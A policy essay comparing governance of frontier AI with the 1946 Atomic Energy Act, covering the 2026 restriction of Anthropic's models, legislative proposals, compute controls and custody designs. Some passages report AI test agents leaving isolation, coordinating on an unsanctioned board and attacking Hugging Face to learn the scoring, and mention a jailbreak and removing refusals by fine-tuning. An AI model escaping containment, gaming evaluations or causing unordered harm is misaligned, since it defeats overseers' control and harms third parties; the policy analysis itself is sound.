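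Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. It is not publicly known whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim before Lutnick acted.

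Lutnick relied on export law, under which giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. It is unsettled whether this covers a foreigner who types questions to a model on an American server. Rasser, citing a legal analysis, points out that the software never leaves the country in that case. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. Three days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organizations, and on June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

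The 1946 Act gave its Commission far more power over private companies than Lutnick had, but it also set out a licensing procedure with a waiting period for Congress. Anthropic had no comparable procedure to rely on in June 2026. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

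### Commerce, the NSA and the Energy Department

Besides its export bureau, the Commerce Department has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models that companies submit voluntarily. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to join OpenAI and Anthropic in these evaluations, but that Commerce took down the web page announcing the agreement soon after publishing it. Trump's June order requires other departments only to consult Commerce about the new classified tests. In June 2026 the civilian testers had no power to stop a release, and the officials who had it gave Anthropic no technical explanation.

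The NSA has more authority under the order and also uses the models itself. According to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, the agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Its staff therefore know a great deal about what a model can do to a well-defended computer, which is a good reason to have them design the tests. But they also have an interest in getting the most capable models early and keeping them from rivals. The Atomic Energy Commission had a comparable conflict because it had to both promote reactors and judge their safety.

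In April, news outlets reported that the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department was still calling the company a risk to national security. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that nobody below the President was setting a single policy for the government.

The Energy Department inherited the Commission's weapons work, but the June order does not name it. The department has secure laboratories, supercomputers and thousands of scientists with clearances. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The department therefore has many of the resources to run a government model, but it has no general authority over private ones.

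### The case for military leadership

Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material and licensed other people's use of it. Most people who now want a larger government role in AI want officials to regulate the companies or guarantee the government's access to their models, and few propose that the state should own the models.

Hegseth argues for military leadership on the grounds of democratic accountability. He wrote that the President and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a President who misuses AI in war, but not the head of a private company. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

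Supporters can add General Nichols's 1948 argument against divided control of the bomb. A military that depends on AI for planning or cyber defense has to know the model will work when needed. Intelligence agencies also have secret information about enemy systems, and a civilian office without it might misjudge how dangerous a model is.

The standard of "all lawful uses" protects Americans only as far as the law does. If Amodei is right that lawmakers did not anticipate AI when they wrote surveillance law, officials could collect and analyze far more information about Americans without breaking any rule. Anthropic tried to limit this by contract, which gave a private company a say over public policy. Congress could set the limits by law instead, making elected officials responsible for them. This would answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives but give him less freedom than he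 asked for.

Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of private companies' AI models, but he did not propose to buy Anthropic or take its research away. On this view, the military would have custody of its copies and decide how to use them, while companies would continue to own and develop the models.

### The case for a civilian agency

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to create a civilian Department of AI. On September 23, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban any AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*).

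The bill would also immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations, a level that leading models reached several years ago. The pause would end once a Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with five years for an ordinary violation of the 1946 ban on private production of fissionable material.

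Sanders argues that you have to brake when you are racing toward a cliff, and that a few technology executives should not write their own rules. If he is right about the danger, a regulator that reviews only finished models would act too late, because building the model is itself the dangerous step. The critics' best reply is that the pause would start before the department could do useful work. Los Alamos lost experienced people while Congress debated the 1946 Act. Sanders and Casar would probably accept some loss of staff at the AI companies, since they want the work to stop. Congress has not passed their bill.

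Rasser proposes a narrower agency that would review the security risks of frontier models. Congress would give it emergency powers designed for AI, money for its own technical staff, and protections against capture, in which the companies or politicians it deals with come to control its decisions. He expects critics to object that the agency would be captured anyway, and answers that the government already acted in June on one company's unverified claim about another company's product, and that a permanent office with set procedures would be harder to use this way. His argument holds even if Amazon was right about the jailbreak, because a sound decision still needs a process that outsiders can trust.

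Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also proposed a civilian body. Others would rather give the job to the Energy Department than start a new agency. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying an advanced system.

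The argument for the Energy Department is largely practical. This civilian department already handles extremely dangerous secrets and makes warheads that another department stores and uses. It could test a model on its own computers without first building a secure laboratory. But its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, habitually hid mistakes, and a department that builds AI for the government might judge private competitors unfairly or overlook risks in its own work.

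All of these bills and proposals would regulate AI. Companies would still own their models, although under the Sanders–Casar bill a company without a charter could do very little with its models.

### The case for nationalization

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long criticized the national security agencies, supports outright nationalization. The general argument for it is that no contract or license can make a company put the public first if its owners want something else, and that if a technology affects jobs, war and political power everywhere, the public should own it and elected officials should answer for it. Public ownership could also let the government use a model for medicine or education even when there was little profit. Regulators usually depend on the companies for information and can only approve or reject what they decide to build.

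Nationalization transfers power to whoever controls the government at the time, so someone who trusts neither Hegseth nor Anthropic would need a public owner independent of the military, which Congress would have to design. The scientists of 1945 faced the same problem and settled on a civilian Commission, though it still spent most of its money on nuclear weapons.

The takeover would also be harder than in 1946, when the government already owned nearly all the atomic plants. The Cairo Review lists disputes over compensation, intellectual property, competition law and the Constitution as obstacles to seizing an AI company. It also argues that the Chinese government, which could take over a company much more easily, has good reason not to. Leading laboratories depend on skilled engineers and fast decisions, and could lose both under state control.

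Trump has shown interest in a milder form of public ownership, in which the government would hold shares in leading AI companies, as it already does in the chipmaker Intel. Shares would give the public part of the profits, but a minority shareholder does not decide which models a company trains or who may use them. The government would gain partial ownership but perhaps none of the other three powers.

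### The case for private ownership with government access

Trump's June order reflects a fourth view, that companies should keep their models while the government gets early access to the most capable ones. The White House credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to burden it with rules. Companies can raise far more money than Congress would probably provide, and they compete to improve their products. Early access gives the government time to fix weaknesses in its networks before criminals get a model that can find them. If officials required licenses instead, developers might tell them less or move some work abroad.

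A voluntary arrangement can become compulsory in practice. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation about major releases. It calls this soft nationalization, in which officials gain control over private companies without owning them, through contracts, security rules, access rights and influence over releases.

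The article predicts that this control would grow in stages. Officials would first require information about models and large computing centers. They would then attach conditions to certain uses or releases, and later direct companies to reserve computing capacity and run secret development projects for the state. The article predicts a full takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. A Chinese breakthrough, a model with alarming new abilities, or growing military dependence on AI could speed up the process.

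The prediction is plausible, since officials have already taken several of these steps. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on powerful models, and the June shutdown showed that the government could interrupt a release without taking ownership. But Commerce withdrew its restriction after 18 days, and Trump's order still lets companies choose whether to participate. The government can also lose interest or change its policy after an election, so one stage does not necessarily lead to the next.

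Unlike nationalization, this arrangement can leave nobody clearly responsible. The Cairo Review observes that officials, intelligence agencies, AI companies and a cloud provider improvised a decision together in the June dispute. A voter who thought the shutdown was a mistake would have trouble knowing whether to blame Commerce, the White House or Amazon's researchers.

### The case against state control

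Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, rejects state control of AI. He has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking the government. In his view, officials cannot know in advance which uses will be valuable, and an approval process tends to favor large companies that can afford lawyers. He thinks courts and ordinary laws can deal with fraud, injury and other harms when they occur.

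The June shutdown is good evidence for this position. Officials used a law of doubtful relevance to cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and gave no public explanation of the danger. Intervention can also defeat its own purpose. The Cairo Review points out that when Washington claims more discretion over American models, foreign customers have more reason to choose Chinese models they can download and run themselves.

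But waiting for harm works best when a court can compensate the victims afterward, and less well for a cyberattack on hospitals or a biological weapon. Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from general release because of what it could do to computer systems, so even a company with a strong commercial reason to sell a model sometimes thinks it too dangerous to sell freely. An opponent of state control can accept such restraint as long as the company chooses it, but must then explain what should happen when another company does not.

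| Proposal or law | Owner | Role of the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 Act (fissionable material) | Government | Holds and makes the material; licenses other uses |
| Hegseth's "all lawful uses" | Companies | Uses its copies without extra contractual limits |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Companies with charters | Bans superintelligence and regulates other advanced AI |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Companies | Tests advanced systems before deployment |
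| Rasser's review agency | Companies | Reviews security risks and orders emergency remedies |
| Outright nationalization | Government | Holds and runs the models |
| June 2026 executive order | Companies | Tests models that developers volunteer |
| Thierer's approach | Companies | Enforces general laws after harm occurs |

### What people take from 1946

People who compare AI with atomic energy often don't use the part of the history that most resembles the current dispute. The National Interest's 2025 article, for instance, draws its lesson from the 1954 law rather than the 1946 Act. The 1954 law supports the case for private ownership under national rules, but it is a weaker guide to AI that the government wants for war, because it left weapons in government hands.

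The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He considered this a reason to oppose the administration's AI policy. If his account is accurate, the officials were describing something close to the 1946 Act's rule on restricted data.

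According to The Cairo Review, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the United States could use its lead in AI to build an international arrangement comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. Like the scientists who opposed the May–Johnson bill, he connects domestic policy with an international agreement. The agency inspects civilian nuclear programs in many countries, but it was founded in 1957, after the Soviet Union and Britain had both built bombs.

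In November 2024, the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that would match or exceed human abilities. It called for long-term government contracts for AI companies and a high defense priority for their supplies. The commission did not specify who would own the resulting system or which department would run it. Congress had to take up the same questions in October 1945, after the bomb had been built.

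## Whether AI has anything like fissionable material

The 1946 Act gave five commissioners power over a whole field of technology because nobody could build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, and the government owned nearly all of both. A similar law for AI would need an ingredient that every developer must have and that officials can find, measure and withhold. The three candidates are the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run models, the model weights, and the knowledge of how to train a good model.

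Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no equivalent of fissionable material. They describe the international controls on nuclear materials as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can do without. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks chips come close, because fewer companies can make them than can make the items the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those items has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

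### Chips, weights and know-how beside plutonium

| | Plutonium in 1946 | Advanced chips and data centers | Model weights | Training know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes | Yes, for now | Only while the developer keeps them secret | Partly, since much of it is public |
| Can officials count it? | Yes, by weight | Roughly, from factory and customs records | No, once copies exist elsewhere | No |
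| Can people copy it? | No | Only with factories that very few companies have | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, by reading, talking or changing jobs |
| Does use consume it? | A bomb does; in storage it lasts for thousands of years | No, but newer chips replace it at the frontier after about four years | No | No, though methods go out of date |
| Does it have large civilian uses? | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes |

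Weights are the least like plutonium. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Spies who stole the bomb's design still needed reactors to make plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

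Know-how is also hard to contain. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that Congress could classify dangerous AI research as it classified atomic research, but they expect First Amendment problems. Courts presume that an order against publishing research is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher think model weights probably get less protection, because they instruct a computer rather than communicate ideas to people. It may therefore be legally easier to restrict sharing weights than sharing methods.

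Even a valid secrecy law might not work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study in which Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak even under security like that of Los Alamos. Today's AI researchers also work for competing companies and move between them, whereas in 1946 nearly everyone who knew how to make plutonium had worked for a government or its contractors.

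That leaves computing power, which people in the field call compute.

### The case for controlling computing power

Almost every advanced AI chip passes through one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, adds that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest features onto the silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the specialized memory. Nvidia designed the chips that supply about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use.

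Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*) puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The figures come largely from customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced chips in Taiwan. A government with the power to demand sales records could make better estimates than an outside institute can from trade data.

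A rough calculation shows why large training runs are hard to hide, unlike a gram of plutonium, which a university chemist in 1946 could have hidden in a drawer. Belfield says the largest runs of 2024 used about 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single chip would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 chips, which would cost about $1 billion at the 2022 price and draw nearly 30 megawatts before cooling. Later runs have been larger.

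Belfield proposes building regulation on this in stages. At first, companies would tell the government about planned runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. Data centers would report how they used their chips. An auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that answered late could be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work. Companies that refused to take part could not buy large numbers of advanced chips.

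Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they go out of date, whereas plutonium that escaped registration in 1946 would still be dangerous today. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using a typical leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release. The computing capacity added each quarter is also doubling about every nine months. If that growth continued steadily, the chips added in any nine months would roughly equal all the earlier ones in computing power. A government that registered only new chips would then cover about half of all capacity after nine months and about seven-eighths after a little over two years.

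### Smuggled chips and cheaper training

Some chips do get past government controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

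Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, warns that its findings on diverted Nvidia chips almost certainly understate the volume. In March 2026 the American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, he and two colleagues are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. If the accusation is true, an inspector who only counts boxes can be fooled, and the coded challenges would be worth the effort.

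Defenders of chip controls can fairly point out that smugglers diverted only a small share of the world's AI compute. If China has about a tenth of the total and smugglers supplied a third of that, the share is about 3 percent. But the world's stock of chips is so large that even a small share is a lot of compute. If their owners gathered them in large enough groups, 660,000 H100s could do more than 20 training runs of the 2024 size at the same time.

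A developer can also use chips without possessing them. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American export rules generally permit them. The 1946 Act barred Americans from helping, even indirectly, to make fissionable material abroad. Congress could similarly restrict rentals by American cloud companies, but it could not so easily restrict a Malaysian company that already owned the chips.

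Better training methods are a more lasting problem than smuggling. *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training methods doubles about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, developers could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing, so the run that took 29,000 chips would take about 3,600. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but a chain reaction always requires some minimum amount, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

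Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency, or a way to spread one training run across many distant sites, would weaken his case. He would reply that the leading companies benefit from better methods too, so the most capable models will still need enormous data centers. That is probably right as long as more computing keeps producing better models. Compute controls can therefore limit who builds the best model in a given year, but they are much less effective at preventing others from reaching a given level of ability.

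The United States also lacks full control of the supply chain. In 1946 the plants that made fissionable material were in Washington State and Tennessee. The most important factories for AI chips are in Taiwan and rely on machines from the Netherlands, so an American law would depend on other governments. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to replicate this technology eventually, partly because export controls give them a strong reason to try. They think controls give the leading country time to do something useful, and so far that seems right.

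### Open-weight models a few months behind

Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, after which no government can recover all the copies. Nothing equivalent existed in 1946. The army had released a general account of the bomb project but had not given away any plutonium.

These open-weight models are a few months behind the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the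 length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced Kimi in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above all but one of the leading American models. China has a small share of the world's compute, so this result suggests that compute does not decide everything. The United States had about seven times as much computing power as China but led by only about three months.

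The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, possibly because developers train their models to do well on tests they can see. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have unreleased models that reach a score long before the public sees them. A state-held AI system would most resemble those unreleased models. Even so, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted about four years, several times longer than any of these gaps.

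A few months can still be useful for defense, but a government with a monopoly on the best model would not be the only one with dangerous abilities. Bogaart and her colleagues report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The same method failed against Chrome. GLM 5.3 could have done the same thing even if a government had locked up every frontier model that month.

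Congress could forbid American companies from publishing model weights. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have stopped Amazon but not Moonshot, a Chinese company whose model was better.

How much this matters depends on how the value of AI grows with its ability. Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest nuclear weapon changes a country's position completely, while a somewhat weaker AI model is just somewhat less useful. If they are right, a state monopoly on the leading model would give a modest, temporary advantage. They admit that a far more capable system could give its first owner a lasting lead. In that case, a three-month lead might matter a great deal to a government, and controls on the largest data centers would be worthwhile even though weaker models were free to download.

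### Plants the government does not own

The atomic plants the public already owned in 1946 had cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. The Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes, so buying even one year's worth of new data centers would cost perhaps 25 times as much as the Manhattan Project. The government would also have to keep spending at that rate, because its chips would otherwise fall behind the frontier within a few years.

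Supporters of nationalization could answer that the state need only take over the companies that train frontier models. Their data centers are a smaller part of the total, since Epoch AI finds that top laboratories do not use a large part of the world's AI compute. But the state would also have to pay for the companies' models and research, and their employees could leave. The state could instead compel companies to cooperate, for example with the Defense Production Act order that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Such an order can make a company supply a model it already has, but it is less likely to get the best work from the people who would have to build the next one.

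### A billion civilian users

No household lost electricity when Congress banned private power reactors. By contrast, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A law reserving frontier models for the state would take a working product from a large part of the world's population, and from most of the companies that might be asked to support the law.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI lacks the clear line between peaceful and military uses that nuclear technology has. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but a model that helps chemists design a drug could also help someone make a nerve agent. The contrast is weaker for 1946, because a power reactor would also have made plutonium. Governments drew the line later, with inspections and limits on enrichment.

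Congress faced much the same overlap in 1946 and could simply ban civilian nuclear power, because a ban deprived people only of a future benefit. With AI, it would have to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones within a single model that people already rely on. Built-in refusals can partly separate these uses, but Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals by further training.

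### A bomb in storage and an agent at work

An atomic bomb in a vault does nothing until somebody takes it out. The 1946 Act and the later disputes over custody therefore dealt with who could hold the bomb and who could order its use. But AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can take harmful actions that nobody ordered.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI had full custody of the models' weights throughout, and its own staff had started the test.

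Klyman and Piliero quote a former American security official, Jason Matheny, who wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI". A coded lock of this kind on a model's weights would help against thieves, and perhaps against a commander who acted without orders. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because people authorized to enter the code would have entered it. The government would also need to limit what a running model can access and be able to stop the model. The 1946 Act has no such provision because bombs did not require one.

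### Which provisions Congress could copy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison gives mixed results when applied to each provision of the 1946 Act.

The Act's licensing rules would transfer best to AI. Section 4 exempted small research reactors from government ownership, and an AI law could similarly exempt small data centers and training runs, requiring a license only above a certain size. Such a law could include Belfield's reports, audits and approvals, and a register of advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the Commission's accounts of plutonium.

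The size limit would be much harder to set for AI. Physics determined how much plutonium a bomb needed, but the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Belfield expects the limit to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But better training methods let developers reach any given dangerous ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the limit. Congress could let an agency revise the number, as it let the Commission add new fissionable materials, but the agency would have to choose between raising it to cover only frontier systems and lowering it to keep covering systems with dangerous abilities.

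The 1946 Act's rule that the government owns all fissionable material would not carry over to AI. Congress could pass an equivalent law, but the government would have to pay for most of the world's AI chips and then run or lease out the services that depend on them. More realistically, the government could own the chips and weights of a system it built for itself, while private companies kept theirs.

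The ban on exports could work for chips if Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea cooperated. In this respect an AI law would have to do the opposite of the 1946 Act, which cut off Britain and Canada.

Congress could probably require strong protection of frontier weights and punish people who stole them. A rule that made AI research secret from the moment anyone thought of it would face First Amendment challenges, and many of the researchers it was meant to keep ignorant would already know the methods. The Commission could demand its plutonium back from a university that misused it. An AI agency could take back chips in the same way, but if it recalled weights, it could never be sure that no copies remained.

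## Which lessons of 1946 carry over to a state-held AI system

If the US government acquired its own frontier model and kept the weights secret, while companies went on selling theirs, Congress would have to decide who should have each of the four powers over that model. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that allows for something similar. It mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI.

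### The four powers over a model

Ownership would cover both the weights and the computers that run them, which could have different owners. If the government owned the weights but rented servers from Amazon, Amazon could see how heavily the model was running and cut it off. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators, since Amazon took its worry about Fable 5 to senior officials.

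Production decisions would be about training, including how large the next model should be, which tests it must pass and which requests it should refuse. Under the 1946 Act, the President set the yearly amount of fissionable material to be produced, which determined how many bombs the country could build but not who could order their use. Training affects how a model responds to orders, so the people who direct training also gain some control over how the model is used.

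Custody of an AI system would mean running it, which includes keeping the servers, user accounts, request logs and off switch. The Commission had to hand over a bomb before anyone could drop it, whereas a model's custodian can keep the weights and let an officer a thousand miles away send requests. Forrestal's argument for storing bombs near the aircraft is therefore much weaker for AI, except on ships and bases that might lose their connection and would need their own copy.

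Reserving decisions about use for one person is harder with an AI system than it was with the bomb. A President can decide personally on a nuclear attack because the question almost never comes up, but an AI model in regular use might receive millions of requests a day. Someone would have to write general rules for ordinary work and list the few uses that need a named official's approval.

### The custodian refuses a cyber operation

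Suppose the military wants the model to break into the network of a hostile country's naval port and disable the cranes that load missiles onto warships. The NSA's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks makes such a request realistic. The model's custodian, a civil servant who runs the data center, rehearses the attack on a replica of the port's network. The cranes stop, but in two rehearsals out of ten the model also spreads to a hospital that uses the same supplier, so the custodian refuses to connect the model to the internet.

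Under the May–Johnson design, the custodian's objection would go to the administrator, who runs daily operations and may be a serving general. He could overrule the custodian that afternoon, and the nine part-time commissioners might hear about it at their next meeting. He would have to keep his deputy fully informed, but the deputy could also be an officer. If the administrator were a civilian who agreed with the custodian, the military could complain to the commissioners but would have no formal appeal beyond them. The attack would still need an order from the President or someone he had authorized to give it. If the President had delegated the decision months earlier, he might never hear about the hospital.

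Under the first McMahon bill, five full-time commissioners would hear the objection, probably the same day. If they supported the custodian, the Secretary of Defense would have no committee to appeal through, so he would go to the White House in person, and the President would probably hear his account first. The President could order the commissioners to connect the model and dismiss any who refused. Senators would find out only if the President dismissed someone, because they would have to confirm a replacement and could ask why the seat was vacant.

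If Congress copied the 1946 Act with the model in place of the bomb, the commissioners would have to consult the Military Liaison Committee, since Congress listed the use of weapons among the military applications. If they still refused, the officers could take the refusal to the service secretaries. If even one secretary agreed with the officers, the dispute could go to the President, who would receive written arguments and make the final decision. The commissioners would also have to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", so its eighteen members should hear about the dispute, though possibly too late, because the Act sets no deadline in hours or days.

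| Design | Who decides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| May–Johnson bill | The administrator, unless the commissioners step in | The deputy; the commissioners, perhaps later |
| First McMahon bill | The commissioners, unless the President overrules them | The commissioners; the President if the military complains; the Senate if he dismisses someone |
| 1946 Act | The commissioners, then the President on appeal | The liaison committee and the Joint Committee; the service secretaries and the President on appeal |

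The President could also bypass the procedure. The Act's delivery clause, rewritten for AI, would let him order the custodian to give the armed forces a copy of the model. The military could then carry out its next operation without asking anyone at the data center. Congress gave a right of appeal to officers whom the Commission had turned down, but not to commissioners who objected to what the military did with a weapon it already had. The Commission's duty to inform the Joint Committee covered only its own activities, so legislators might not hear about that operation.

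### Civilians in charge

The Commission's record supports the first lesson, that a civilian label by itself determines little about how an agency behaves. Civilians ran the agency during the nuclear buildup and revoked Oppenheimer's clearance. The agency also kept military personnel in its operations during the changeover (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). Its conduct depended more on its orders, its secrecy and who could overrule it than on whether its members were civilians.

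The choice between civilian and military control could matter more for AI in one respect. In 1946 almost everything the plants produced was useful mainly for bombs, so a civilian board had little to divide among other users. A frontier model can help design drugs or check tax returns as soon as it is finished, and this work competes with military work for the same chips. An officer in charge would have good reason to put the military first. A civilian might do the same under pressure, so Congress would do better to reserve a share of computing time for nonmilitary work than to rely on whether a civilian or an officer allocates it.

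### A voice and an appeal for the military

Vandenberg's committee gave the armed services a formal voice but no vote through the Military Liaison Committee. Congress kept that body when it replaced the entire text of the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (US Congress, 1954). The 2026 dispute over Claude shows how quickly a conflict can escalate without such a body. Only the courts could arbitrate between Hegseth and Amodei, and the government went from an ultimatum to a ban on Anthropic's products in three days.

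This lesson carries over with two changes. First, the appeal has to work in both directions, because a custodian who has delivered a copy needs some way to object to how the military uses it. Second, the military would be only one of several departments that wanted the model, so a liaison committee for the armed services alone would give them better access to the President than the health department had, which was reasonable for bombs but is doubtful for AI.

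To be visible, an appeal also has to leave a record. The officers of 1946 could make written recommendations, but the public could not read them. Congress could require both sides to put their reasons in writing, give legislators a copy within a day or two, and publish at least the number of appeals and how the President decided them.

### Custody and locks

The history of the bomb strongly supports the lesson that a second agency's custody is a weak check without technical locks. The Commission's few custodians worked among hundreds of servicemen, and coded locks later protected against unauthorized use better than the custodians had.

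Custody is a stronger check on AI than it was on atomic weapons, as long as the weights stay in one place. A few people at a data center can record every request, refuse any of them, and stop the model halfway through a task. They lose these powers once the military has its own copy, unless that copy also has a lock.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes two possible locks from a RAND study. One is a chip that works only while it has a valid license. The other is a chip that can connect only to a fixed set of other chips, so nobody can assemble a large cluster. If licenses expired every week, a copy of the AI system on a military base would stop unless the custodian renewed them. RAND concluded that such chips were possible in principle but might take several years to develop and deploy.

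A license would not have protected the hospital in the example, because everyone involved was authorized to run the model. It also gives considerable power to whoever issues it. Two offices could each hold part of the key, but then either one could disable the military's copy during a war.

### Promoters and inspectors

Section 12 of the 1946 Act let the Commission write the safety rules for the plants it ran. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974, partly to "upgrade the regulation" of nuclear power, according to the Ford Library summary of the bill.

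The 1974 split left out the government's own weapons plants, which are a closer parallel to a state-held model than private reactors are. Congress waited more than a decade to give the plants an outside inspector, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must give it access and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. If Congress regulated only private AI companies, it would repeat the omission, and the most closely guarded model would be overseen only by the people who run it.

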